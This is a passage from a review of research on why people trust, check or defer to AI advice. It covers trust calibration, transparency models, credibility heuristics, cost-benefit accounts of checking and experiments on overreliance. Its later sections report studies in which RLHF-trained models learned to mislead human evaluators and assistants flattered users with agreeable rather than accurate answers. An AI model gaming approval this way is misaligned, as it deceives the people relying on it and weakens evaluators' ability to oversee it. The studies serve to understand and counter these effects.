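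According to Lee and See, people process information about a system in three ways: analytically, by reasoning from evidence; analogically, by judging from category, rule or reputation, as when someone trusts an engineer because of the education and regulation behind the title; and affectively, by responding with feeling. Lee and See think feeling influences reasoning more than reasoning influences feeling. Gossip can also change how people respond to a system. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were offset this effect.

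An explanation is information about process, so on this theory it should bring users' trust closer to the system's actual capability. The manager should trust the software's verdict on an accountant less if it marked him down for having no sales experience, and more if it marked him down for lacking a required qualification. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better than a complex one that its users can't understand.

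This prediction assumes that the explanation is faithful. Presentation also affects trust. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. Neither feature was obviously related to the quality of the source.

### Levels of transparency

Lee and See describe what trust should rest on. A later model describes what an interface should show. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted a theory of how people keep track of a changing environment. On that theory, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The model, known as SAT, has a corresponding level of information for each step:

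- Level 1 is the system's current state, goals and proposed action. The software is looking for people who will pass probation and recommends against this candidate.
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Employment gaps counted against the candidate, and the software had no references to consult.
- Level 3 is its projection of the outcome, including uncertainty. The candidate has a 45% chance of passing probation, but the software has seen few similar cases.

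People don't always need all three levels. In an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result. Reading more information can increase workload, although a level 3 projection can save the operator from predicting the result themselves.

Chen and colleagues expect a transparent interface to help people distinguish right advice from wrong, so that they accept more of the right advice and override more of the wrong. They say they don't expect trust to rise with transparency, because showing more of an unreliable system should lower trust.

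Chen, Barnes and colleagues later summarized experiments with military systems and reported that as the systems became more transparent, people performed better and saw them as more trustworthy. The model predicts the better performance, but the increase in trust supports the model only if people had previously trusted the systems too little.

A test outside the military gave the theory partial support. In *The Impact of AI Transparency and Reliability on Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) had 54 people predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. One group saw only the AI's prediction, a second also saw how the two most important features related to income, and a third saw the AI's confidence as well. Every participant worked with the AI at 60%, 75% and 90% accuracy. At 75% and 90%, the extra information had no detectable effect on whether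 people accepted the AI's predictions. At 60%, people who saw it accepted more of the correct predictions but did not reject more of the wrong ones.

The lack of an effect on wrong predictions counts against the theory, since an AI that is wrong 40% of the time gives people many errors to notice. But each group had only 18 people, and each person saw only eight wrong predictions at that error rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Wang and colleagues also found that people with the most information took longer to correctly reject a prediction than those with the least, perhaps because they were thinking harder.

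### Interface cues and shortcuts

Communication researchers who study online credibility focus on surface features, which trust calibration treats mainly as a source of error. Sundar (2008) argues in *The MAIN Model* that when people face more information than they can assess, they judge it by cues from the technology that delivers it. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, which are four kinds of affordance. An affordance is a capability of a technology that suggests an action to its user. For example, a chat window suggests typing a question.

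In this model, an affordance conveys a cue, and the cue triggers a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that people use to judge the quality of the content and therefore its credibility. For example, live chat with an agent on a shopping site brings to mind the rule that good service means good quality, and the visitor then finds the site's information more credible. She may not notice any of these steps, and if asked why she believes the site, she may say only that it feels credible.

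Two of Sundar's heuristics concern authority. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are objective. He proposed it to explain why people rated identical news stories more highly when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. The authority heuristic is the rule of thumb that official sources and topic experts should be believed. Wednesday's "As a specialist" wording encourages the manager to apply the authority heuristic. But it also sounds like a person, and Sundar expects humanlike features to weaken the machine heuristic, so it could make the software seem more expert but less objective.

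A heuristic affects judgement only if the person notices the cue, has the rule ready in memory and considers it relevant to the question. People can also use heuristics carefully. For example, a manager who knows that a professional body certified the software can think carefully about how much to rely on that certificate.

The MAIN model implies that both the form and the content of an explanation influence people. Percentages, technical vocabulary and a tidy layout can suggest competence, even to a manager who never reads the reasons. Sundar also lists heuristics that have the opposite effect, such as dismissing impressive features as flash without substance. Similarly, *AI Agency in Fact-Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a positive machine heuristic (machines are objective and accurate) from a negative one (machines are simplistic and miss nuance).

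This flexibility makes the model hard to test. Whether an explanation raises or lowers trust, researchers can say afterward that it triggered a heuristic with that effect. The model can be proved wrong only if researchers specify the cue and the heuristic in advance, then measure whether the cue triggered the heuristic.

### Explanations as arguments and as cues

Sundar drew on two older theories of persuasion, which also describe what happens when people do read the content. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people who take the central route evaluate a message's content, while those who take the peripheral route respond to features such as the attractiveness of its source. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes systematic processing, which analyses the relevant information, from heuristic processing, which applies simple rules.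 Sundar's example of such a rule is "length implies strength", which leads people to conclude that a long message is strong without considering what it says.

Whether people make the effort to examine the software's reasons depends on motivation and ability. A manager filling a post on her own team has the motivation, but she also needs time and knowledge. If she has never heard of the accounting package, she can't tell whether experience with it matters, and she may assume the recommendation is sound simply because it comes with two reasons.

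The same explanation can work as an argument for one person and as a cue for another. Suppose that people accept 60% of the software's verdicts when they see no reasons, and that researchers then add weak ones, such as "the candidate's CV uses an unusual font". Careful readers now accept 45%, because they notice that the reasons are poor, while hurried readers accept 75%, because they take the presence of any reasons as a sign that the verdict is sound. If the sample contains equal numbers of each, the average remains 60%, and the researchers may conclude that explanations have no effect, although they have large effects in opposite directions. To detect these effects, researchers have to compare weak reasons with strong ones and measure how closely each person attended.

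In Chaiken's model, heuristics can also influence systematic processing. Sundar gives the example of a young person who learns that a medical association recommends certain safe-sex practices and infers that casual sex must be common. She thinks about the message, but its source influences what she concludes. Similarly, a manager who has read the word "specialist" may study the CV for evidence that supports the specialist. She may spend ten minutes on it and still give the employment gaps more weight than she would have on her own, so the time spent on a decision is weak evidence of independent reasoning.

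Careful reading also protects people only from arguments that look weak. A language model can write fluent and relevant reasons for a wrong verdict, and even a motivated, able reader may find them convincing.

### Two systems of thought, or three

*Information Triage*, a dissertation proposal on credibility judgements, describes Chaiken's theory as one of the dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, low-effort thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. Psychologists often call these System 1 and System 2. In one version of dual-process theory, people rely on System 1 by default and start to analyse a problem only when they notice a conflict or feel uncertain.

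The hiring manager may therefore accept a plausible verdict without analysing it. An explanation with smooth, familiar reasons may make this more likely by removing the uncertainty that would have made her think. But an explanation can also help by giving users something to disagree with. If a stated reason is that the candidate has never used the accounting package, and the manager remembers seeing it on the CV, the contradiction should make her look again.

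*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) argues that two systems, intuition (System 1) and deliberation (System 2), are no longer enough. It adds System 3, artificial cognition, which it describes as external to the brain, automated, data-driven and dynamic, meaning that it responds to people as they work. According to the paper, System 3 can supply an answer before intuition does or in place of deliberation. It can also help people think by offering options or pointing out contradictions.

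Their main prediction is cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats it as her own judgement. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates a specific task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator. A manager who asks a chatbot to total a candidate's years of experience is offloading. She surrenders if she asks whether to hire the candidate and repeats the answer as her own opinion.

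Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be more likely when the AI's output is fast, fluent and apparently authoritative, and deliberation to be more likely when the output violates expectations or is harder to process. An explanation should therefore increase surrender if it makes the answer read more smoothly, and reduce it if it reveals something unexpected. They also predicted, and found in their experiments, that people who surrender are accurate when the AI is right and inaccurate when it is wrong.

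But that pattern alone can't establish surrender, because anyone who defers to an AI, for good reasons or bad, becomes less accurate when it errs. This includes the user in the earlier worked example, who followed the best policy available to her. To tell surrender from reasonable deference, researchers also need to know what the person believed about the AI and whether they could have checked its answer.

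A more basic objection is that an AI is a tool or a source of information, not a cognitive system of the person who consults it. A colleague is also external and responsive, and has learned from experience. People sometimes adopt a colleague's opinions without thinking, but nobody needs an extra cognitive system to describe that. The listener still accepts or rejects the opinion, quickly or slowly, with their existing two systems. On this view, cognitive surrender is System 1 accepting an answer from outside.

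Shaw and Nave anticipate this objection and argue that treating AI as a tool ignores its autonomy and how people decide, moment by moment, whether to trust or override it. A defender could add that a chatbot is always available and answers the exact question with almost no effort from the user, so people may consult it before they have formed any view of their own, which they rarely do with a colleague. But this is a difference in speed and effort, which a theory of sources can include.

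In a critique written with the help of the AI model Claude, Shimabukuro objects that Shaw and Nave haven't shown that their theory predicts anything different from automation bias. He also notes that they describe six routes through the three systems but tested only two. His third objection is that they never engage with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, which holds that an outside resource can be part of a person's mind if it plays the same role as an inner process. This objection is less convincing, because Shaw and Nave cite the thesis and say they are building on it.

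To help settle the dispute, researchers could give people the same written answers at the same speed, attribute them to an AI or to a human expert with the same record, and see whether people scrutinise them differently. If they don't, the simpler view that AI is a source explains the results. This view also has a practical advantage, because it makes sense to ask whether a source has warranted authority on a question, and people can easily forget to ask this if they think of the AI as part of their own mind.

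### The cost of checking

The theories so far don't explain why the same person checks one piece of advice and accepts another unchecked. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) draw on behavioural economics to propose that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the costs and benefits of relying on the AI against those of doing the task themselves or verifying the AI's answer. Few people, for instance, would send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss without reading it, because a mistake could have serious consequences and a quick read would catch it.

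Vasconcelos and colleagues state the comparison in words. In a simple version that assumes checking never leads the user to reject right advice, she should check when

(1 − *p*) × *h* × *V* > *k*

Here *p* is her estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *h* is the chance that a check would catch and correct an error, *V* is what catching an error is worth to her, and *k* is the time and effort that checking takes.

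Suppose the manager thinks the software is right 80% of the time, a check catches half of its errors, and each error caught is worth $30 to her. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × $30 = $3. If a check takes ten minutes with the CV and her time is worth 50 cents a minute, it costs $5, so she accepts the verdict without checking. The table shows how an explanation could change this.

| Situation | *p* | *V* | Expected gain from checking | Cost (*k*) | Choice |
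|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 80% | $30 | $3.00 | $5.00 | Accept |
| Reasons that take four minutes to check | 80% | $30 | $3.00 | $2.00 | Check |
| Reasons that take ten minutes to check | 80% | $30 | $3.00 | $5.00 | Accept |
| Four-minute reasons that raise her opinion of the software | 90% | $30 | $1.50 | $2.00 | Accept |
| The same reasons, with twice as much at stake | 90% | $60 | $3.00 | $2.00 | Check |

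The fourth row combines the opposing effects of transparency described at the start. The reasons make checking quicker, but they also raise perceived authority, which lowers the expected gain from checking. With these numbers, the manager checks if she still estimates the software's accuracy at below about 87% after seeing the reasons. Above that, she accepts the verdict without a check, as she did when she saw no reasons, even though she could verify the explanation in four minutes.

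Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In one kind of task, people answered questions about a passage, and checking the written explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed calories for each ingredient, which were about as hard to judge as the total. Both are like the third row of the table, where the explanation doesn't make checking easier.

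The account predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance more when they are easy to understand and when the task is hard, since they save more work on hard tasks. It also predicts that higher rewards for accuracy will reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for these predictions in experiments in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI.

They tried to keep trust constant, so their experiments provide little evidence about authority. They called the system simply "the AI", described its answers as suggestions and didn't tell people how accurate it was. In the inequality, they varied *k* and *V* and tried to keep *p* constant. The fourth row therefore extends the theory beyond what their experiments tested.

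A cost-benefit theory can also become too flexible. If researchers can infer mental effort only from people's choices, they can explain any choice by assuming a suitable amount of effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring in money how much people valued different explanations. Another problem is that the manager has to decide whether the reasons are worth checking before she knows how long checking will take or what she will find. She may guess from the length of the text or the look of the page, which are the cues Sundar describes.

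### Where the theories agree and conflict

Much of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The peripheral route, heuristic processing and System 1 all refer to quick judgement with little analysis, while the central route, systematic processing and System 2 all refer to effortful evaluation. Sundar's machine heuristic closely resembles Lee and See's analogical trust, since in both a person judges a system by its category. Motivation and ability in persuasion theory roughly correspond to *V* and *k* in the inequality, because people have more reason to think when more is at stake, and checking takes less effort when they have the time and knowledge. Cognitive surrender overlaps heavily with the commission errors that researchers observed in cockpits in the 1990s.

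Trust calibration and the cost-benefit account explain overreliance differently. In the first, people rely too much mainly because they think too highly of the system. In the second, someone with an accurate opinion of the system may still accept its errors because checking is too much work. Skitka's students followed an aid that they underrated, which is hard to explain with a simple version of the trust theory. Lee and See can reply that workload affects whether trust leads to reliance, and that people who have other tasks to do detect fewer failures of reliable automation. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that correcting trust may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

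Calibration and scrutiny can conflict. If the manager learns that her software is right 95% of the time, not 80% as she had thought, her trust becomes better calibrated. But the expected gain from a check falls from $3 to 75 cents, so she checks less and misses a larger share of the remaining errors. Lee and See similarly note that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though it will sometimes lead to a wrong outcome. A designer therefore has to decide whether users need only well-calibrated trust or also need to catch individual errors.

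The theories also differ on whether people choose their shortcuts. On the cost-benefit account, people adjust their effort to the stakes, so paying them more for accuracy should make them check more carefully. On the MAIN model, a cue can affect judgement before a person has weighed anything, so a reward would help only if it made them stop and examine the cue. Dual-process theory is compatible with both, since a reward may prompt System 2 to intervene, but only if the person senses something to examine.

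The theories differ most clearly when Tuesday's two reasons are bad. Trust calibration predicts that bad reasons will lower the manager's trust, provided she can understand them. Under the MAIN model, they could raise it. The persuasion theories predict that the effect depends on how closely she reads the reasons, and the cost-benefit account predicts that it depends on how quickly she can work out that they are bad.

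| Framework | What transparency does | What authority does | Prediction when the AI adds an explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust calibration, with the SAT levels | Informs users about performance, process and purpose | Increases reliance, and should match capability | Trust moves towards capability, and users accept more right advice and less wrong advice | Clear, faithful explanations raise trust in reliable and unreliable systems alike |
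| MAIN model | Supplies cues that trigger heuristics | Is itself a judgement that cues produce | Credibility changes with the form of the explanation, even if the content stays the same | Changing the cues has no effect on credibility, although people notice them and consider them relevant |
| Persuasion theories | Supplies arguments for careful readers and cues for others | Serves as a cue, and can bias careful reading | Weak reasons lower acceptance among careful readers and raise it among hurried ones | The quality of the reasons matters as much to hurried readers as to careful ones |
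| Dual-process theory, with System 3 | Triggers deliberation if it exposes a conflict, and may prevent it if it reads smoothly | Makes people more likely to adopt an answer without deliberating | Fluent explanations increase surrender, and surprising ones reduce it | Fluency and surprise make no difference to scrutiny; for System 3 specifically, people treat identical answers from a human expert in the same way |
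| Cost-benefit account | Lowers verification cost, if the explanation is easy to check | Reduces the expected gain from checking | Overreliance falls if checking becomes cheap enough, especially on hard tasks | Overreliance stays the same when checking becomes much cheaper and errors more costly, with trust held constant |

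## What makes an AI seem authoritative?

Unlike Wednesday's screening software, which described itself as a specialist in talent assessment, most AI systems don't claim to be specialists, yet people sometimes treat them as authorities. Researchers have studied whether the cause is the label "AI", people's general faith in machines, the length and confidence of the answers, or the warnings that accompany them.

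Few of these studies measured perceived authority, which depends on how users rate the AI compared with themselves. Ratings of trust or credibility cover only how users rate the AI. A hiring manager who thinks her software is right 80% of the time may call it credible, but she doesn't see it as an authority if she thinks she is right 90% of the time. If she is filling a technical post and thinks the software is right 60% of the time and she is right only 50% of the time, she sees it as an authority, even though she might rate its credibility as poor.

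### The machine label

Sundar's machine heuristic predicts that people will think better of content when they know a machine produced it. Recent experiments mostly have not found this effect. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short tweet in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label had no significant overall effect on ratings of credibility, objectivity, bias or accuracy. People who believed more strongly in machine objectivity gave more favourable ratings, and in a follow-up analysis, only their ratings differed between the journalist and the bot. But the link between this belief and favourable ratings was measured across a sample that included people who saw the journalist, so it may partly reflect a habit of rating everything generously.

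In other experiments, labeling a text as AI-written made it less credible. In *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle gave 734 people a science article written by a GPT model. When the label named an AI as the author instead of a human, people's credibility ratings were lower by about a third of a standard deviation for the message and about a quarter of a standard deviation for the source.

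In February 2024, 1,059 German adults read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from either a chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy, by 5.64 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. They also rated the scientist as more objective, the reverse of what the machine heuristic predicts. This difference in perceived objectivity accounted for more than half of the difference in trust. However, the scientist was a professor, a title that carries authority of its own, whereas Jung and colleagues made the easier comparison between a bot and a journalist.

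The label may also have a weak average effect because it prompts two opposite beliefs. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults social media posts that either an AI or human fact-checkers had flagged as false. Participants saw contradicting evidence, a note about suspicious wording or no explanation. They trusted the fact-checker more if they thought of algorithms as objective and precise, and less if they thought algorithms lacked human judgement. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, these beliefs offset each other, so people trusted the AI and the humans equally overall.

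People understood the evidence-based explanation better than the one about wording, but it was also more likely to make them think that algorithms lack human judgement. This is probably because people think machines are good at spotting telltale phrases, but that humans are better at piecing evidence together. So a clearer explanation can still lower an AI's perceived authority if it draws attention to work that people think machines do badly.

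University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments in the US and UK on belief in false news. AI fact-checkers generally reduced that belief more than human fact-checkers did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both, and often gave more weight to the news outlet's reputation.

The AI label can also affect behaviour in ways that ratings would not predict. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment on risky decisions by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to rely on it too much, even when it conflicted with other information or their own interests. This fits the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, but it is hard to reconcile with the low credibility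 ratings for AI authors. People may think a chatbot is a poor science writer and still follow its numerical advice, so ratings from one kind of task are weak evidence of what people will do in another.

### General trust in automation

*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026), a survey of 610 people, comes closer to measuring perceived authority. It uses the word "algority" for a person's tendency to grant epistemic authority to algorithms where they might otherwise defer to human experts. Respondents answered questions about their trust in automation, their belief that automated systems perform perfectly and their respect for authority. They then said whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend who suggested another route, and whether they would rather have an AI or humans judge them in a criminal case, a job interview or a loan application.

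People who trusted automation more were slightly more willing to defer to AI. The statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.15, for predictions about dating, to 0.26, for replacing experts with AI. The largest explains only about 7% of the variation. When the researchers split respondents into higher-trust and lower-trust groups, that association fell to 0.07, a bigger drop than such a split usually causes, and was no longer significant in a two-sided test. They concluded that the differences were too small to matter much in practice.

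People with more respect for authority in general were not more deferential to AI. In the criminal case, they were slightly less willing to accept an AI's judgement (correlation of −0.11).

The survey can't show whether trust in automation causes deference. The researchers recruited computer science students in Milan and then others through personal contacts, between November 2022 and January 2024, when chatbots were new to most people. The questions compared AI with people such as judges, experts or a friend, so a respondent could prefer an AI to a judge and still think she knows better than either.

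### Length, references and consistency

The form of an answer can also affect how much people believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read questions and a language model's explanations, then estimate the chance that each of the model's answers was right. Many of the questions came from academic and professional exams, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on.

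People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. Koch reports that longer explanations also did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, so the extra length apparently raised confidence in both.

Participants may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions so that the models' own confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, which meant the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone with an accurate opinion of how a chatbot does on everyday questions would have overestimated it on these. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, which comes from comparing long explanations with short ones. But Steyvers and colleagues didn't vary how fluent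 the explanations were, so their experiment doesn't show whether fluency has the same effect when length is fixed.

References can also make an AI seem authoritative. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust output that contains references even if the sources are irrelevant or don't exist, but their trust usually falls once they check the references and find them inaccurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes research in which access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations raise trust even though the support is weak. So the benefit depends on someone opening the source. A manager who reads "according to the candidate's former employer" without checking the source doesn't know whether the employer said it.

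*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites work in which people looking up information were largely sensitive to the consistency of a model's responses, but less so to their correctness. Inconsistency is a useful warning because two contradictory answers can't both be right, but consistency is weaker evidence of correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

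### Stated confidence

The wording of an AI's answer can greatly affect how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an AI's answer depending on its opening phrase.

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
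| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Chance could therefore explain the smaller differences, but not the full range from 4% to 96%. Most people relied on "I would answer it's" even though it expresses no particular degree of confidence, so an AI may seem sure without expressing high confidence, as long as it leaves out doubt.

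Responding to stated confidence is sensible if the AI is right more often when it sounds sure. Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of matching a model's wording to its internal confidence. They calculated that confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers, and had the models write explanations in low-, medium- and high-confidence wording. When the wording matched, people's confidence in the answers moved closer to the model's, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas longer explanations had only made them more confident overall.

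This works only as well as the model's internal confidence predicts its errors, and the wording a model chooses may not reflect that confidence. The evidence on whether more capable models sound surer is mixed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which more capable models expressed more confidence. Koch cites work by Qazi and colleagues on fact-checking in several languages, in which smaller models were more confident but less accurate. A user who compares two chatbots by how sure they sound could therefore choose the less accurate one.

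How an interface displays uncertainty also affects how much people rely on the AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), marking it on relations within the answer, and giving one rating for the whole output. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking relations didn't change agreement, but people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI. Displaying uncertainty can thus increase trust in the system if people assume that it has already flagged everything that needs checking.

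The confidence an AI expresses can also affect how confident people are in their own judgements. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch describes, people's self-confidence followed the AI's, even after they stopped working with the AI. Feedback on their answers reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

### Disclaimers

Many chatbots permanently display a warning that they can make mistakes. In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a stronger warning on 508 adults, who read a chat in which an AI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

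The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It slightly lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity, but by less than the minimum effect the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. People's existing attitudes to chatbots predicted all three ratings far more strongly than the warning did. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had read on the data sources. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention does not fully explain it.

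The chat was factually correct, so the warning could not have helped anyone find an error. A warning might have more effect when an answer is visibly doubtful. But even an effective general disclaimer could only make users more cautious overall. It appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it can't show them which ones to doubt.

### Which cues track accuracy?

A cue helps a user judge individual answers if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that it writes "I am certain" with 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an answer is right when the phrase appears is

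(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 92%

If the phrase appeared with 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the chance that the answer is right would stay at 80%. The user should then ignore the phrase, however persuasive it sounds.

| Influence | Does it separate right answers from wrong ones? | What the studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| Machine label | No, it is the same for every answer | Trust, credibility, belief in false news, reliance |
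| Trust in automation | No, it belongs to the user | Preference for AI over other people |
| Length | Not in the experiment that varied it | Belief that the answer is right |
| References | Yes, if the user checks that they exist and support the claim | Trust |
| Consistency | Partly, since contradictions reveal an error but a model can repeat one | Reliance |
| Stated confidence | Yes, if the wording matches a model's confidence and that confidence predicts its errors | Reliance, belief that the answer is right |
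| General disclaimer | No, it is the same for every answer | Trustworthiness, credibility, objectivity |

Only the survey on trust in automation had people rank AI against another source of judgement. No study in the table included a direct question about whether the AI was better placed than the participant to answer. High reliance is not clear evidence that participants thought it was, because Skitka's students followed an aid that they rated below their other instruments.

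A label or a disclaimer can still carry information about a system as a whole. If AI systems are better than people at a task, the label is a reason to give their advice on that task more weight.

### Training on human approval

Cues can also lose their value because of how developers train a model. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. The method rewards approval, which matches correctness only as far as the raters can recognise a correct answer.

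Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 70% of polished wrong answers and 30% of clumsy wrong ones. Training favours the right answer when the model can find it, but when it can't, the model can still raise its approval rate from 30% to 70% by polishing a wrong answer. The harder the problems are for the model and its raters, the more of the reward comes from presentation.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that, in question answering and programming, RLHF training raised human approval without necessarily making answers more correct. The training also made people worse at evaluating the answers. On programming problems, evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they approved substantially more wrong answers. In question answering, evaluators marked more wrong arguments as correct with complete confidence, while in programming they were mainly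 75% confident in their mistakes.

The flaw seems to lie in the reward, not in the optimisation alone. When the researchers optimised models for a reward that better reflected correctness, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. These results are from 2024, and developers have since changed their models and training methods, so the size of the effect may be different now. The incentive remains wherever developers reward models for approval from people who can't check the answer.

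This kind of training makes some cues less informative than they used to be. In the earlier example, 80% of all answers were right, compared with 92% of those in which the chatbot said "I am certain." If training leads the chatbot to use the phrase with 50% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones, only 83% of the answers with the phrase will be right. A user who learned to trust the phrase from the older version will now be too confident in those answers.

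Training AI on human approval also rewards agreement. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Alnasser and colleagues, found that assistants trained with RLHF tend to give agreeable answers over accurate ones, and traced this partly to biases in human raters' preferences. Cheng and colleagues (2025) later broadened the idea to "social sycophancy", in which a model avoids challenging a user's feelings, assumptions or self-image.

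### When the user disagrees

A user who doubts an answer can test it by objecting. Suppose the manager tells a chatbot that the candidate has in fact used the accounting package for three years. The chatbot thanks her, apologises and repeats its advice. She may take the apology as a sign that it has reconsidered, and accept the advice more readily than before.

Alnasser and colleagues studied how often models respond like this. They asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as health, law, finance and history, then challenged each answer with scripted objections. In some objections, they told the model that its claim was false, lacked evidence, rested on flawed reasoning or contradicted established knowledge. In others, used when the question called for advice, they told it that it was not qualified to advise or that its advice could cause harm. Another language model classified the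 32,340 replies, and the researchers checked a sample of its classifications against human judgements.

The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. Yet they validated the user, by apologising, praising or agreeing, in 85.1% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology. Of these, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies without an apology, so an apology is only slight evidence that the model has changed its position. It is better evidence of how forcefully the user objected, since models apologised in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones.

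Just over half of the replies gave some reasoning for the claim, but only 12.0% named a source. When the objection was that the advice lacked evidence, models kept their advice 9.4 percentage points more often than they did on average.

A model should hold firm only if its first answer was right. Two AI judges rated about 96% of the first answers to the factual questions correct, so a model that gave way on those questions was nearly always abandoning a right answer. This left few wrong answers for testing whether models defend right answers more firmly than wrong ones. If they do, a user can learn something about whether an answer is right by objecting to it. Otherwise, a firm reply will make the AI look more authoritative without giving the user a reason to believe it.

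Models also passed authority to someone else, usually by recommending a professional. They did this in 57.3% of replies about health advice and 49.4% about legal advice, but in only about 14% of replies about politics and religion and 5.7% of replies to factual questions. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that whether a recognised professional is available matters more than the stakes alone.

Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.2 dropped its original claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter model dropped it in 40%. More capable models were not consistently firmer. When users objected that advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 points less often than it usually did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often. Users who have learned how to interpret one chatbot's persistence therefore can't safely interpret another's the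 same way.

The conversations were artificial, each with a single objection and no human user, so the experiment shows how models present their authority but not how people respond to it. A user might see an apology as open-mindedness or as weakness. A referral to a lawyer could lower her opinion of the chatbot's legal knowledge but raise her opinion of its judgement.

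## What happens to people's own reasoning when an AI offers an answer?

A hiring manager who sees an AI's recommendation, "Do not interview", before she opens the CV never learns what she would have thought without the recommendation. Researchers can find out what people would have done on average by giving the same questions to one group with an AI and another without. Two sets of experiments did this with chatbots set up to be wrong much of the time. Shaw and Nave counted how many reasoning problems people solved. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also counted how often people declined to answer.

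### Reasoning problems with a chatbot

Shaw and Nave used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In a problem of this kind, a notebook and a pen might cost $2.20 together, with the notebook costing $2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but many people will think it costs 20.

In the first study, 121 people worked alone in a university laboratory, and 238 others could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. People with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

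People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include problems on which people never opened the chatbot. They amount to a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14, though the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15. Confidence averaged 65 out of 100 without the chatbot and 77 with it, and it was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot was set to be wrong more often.

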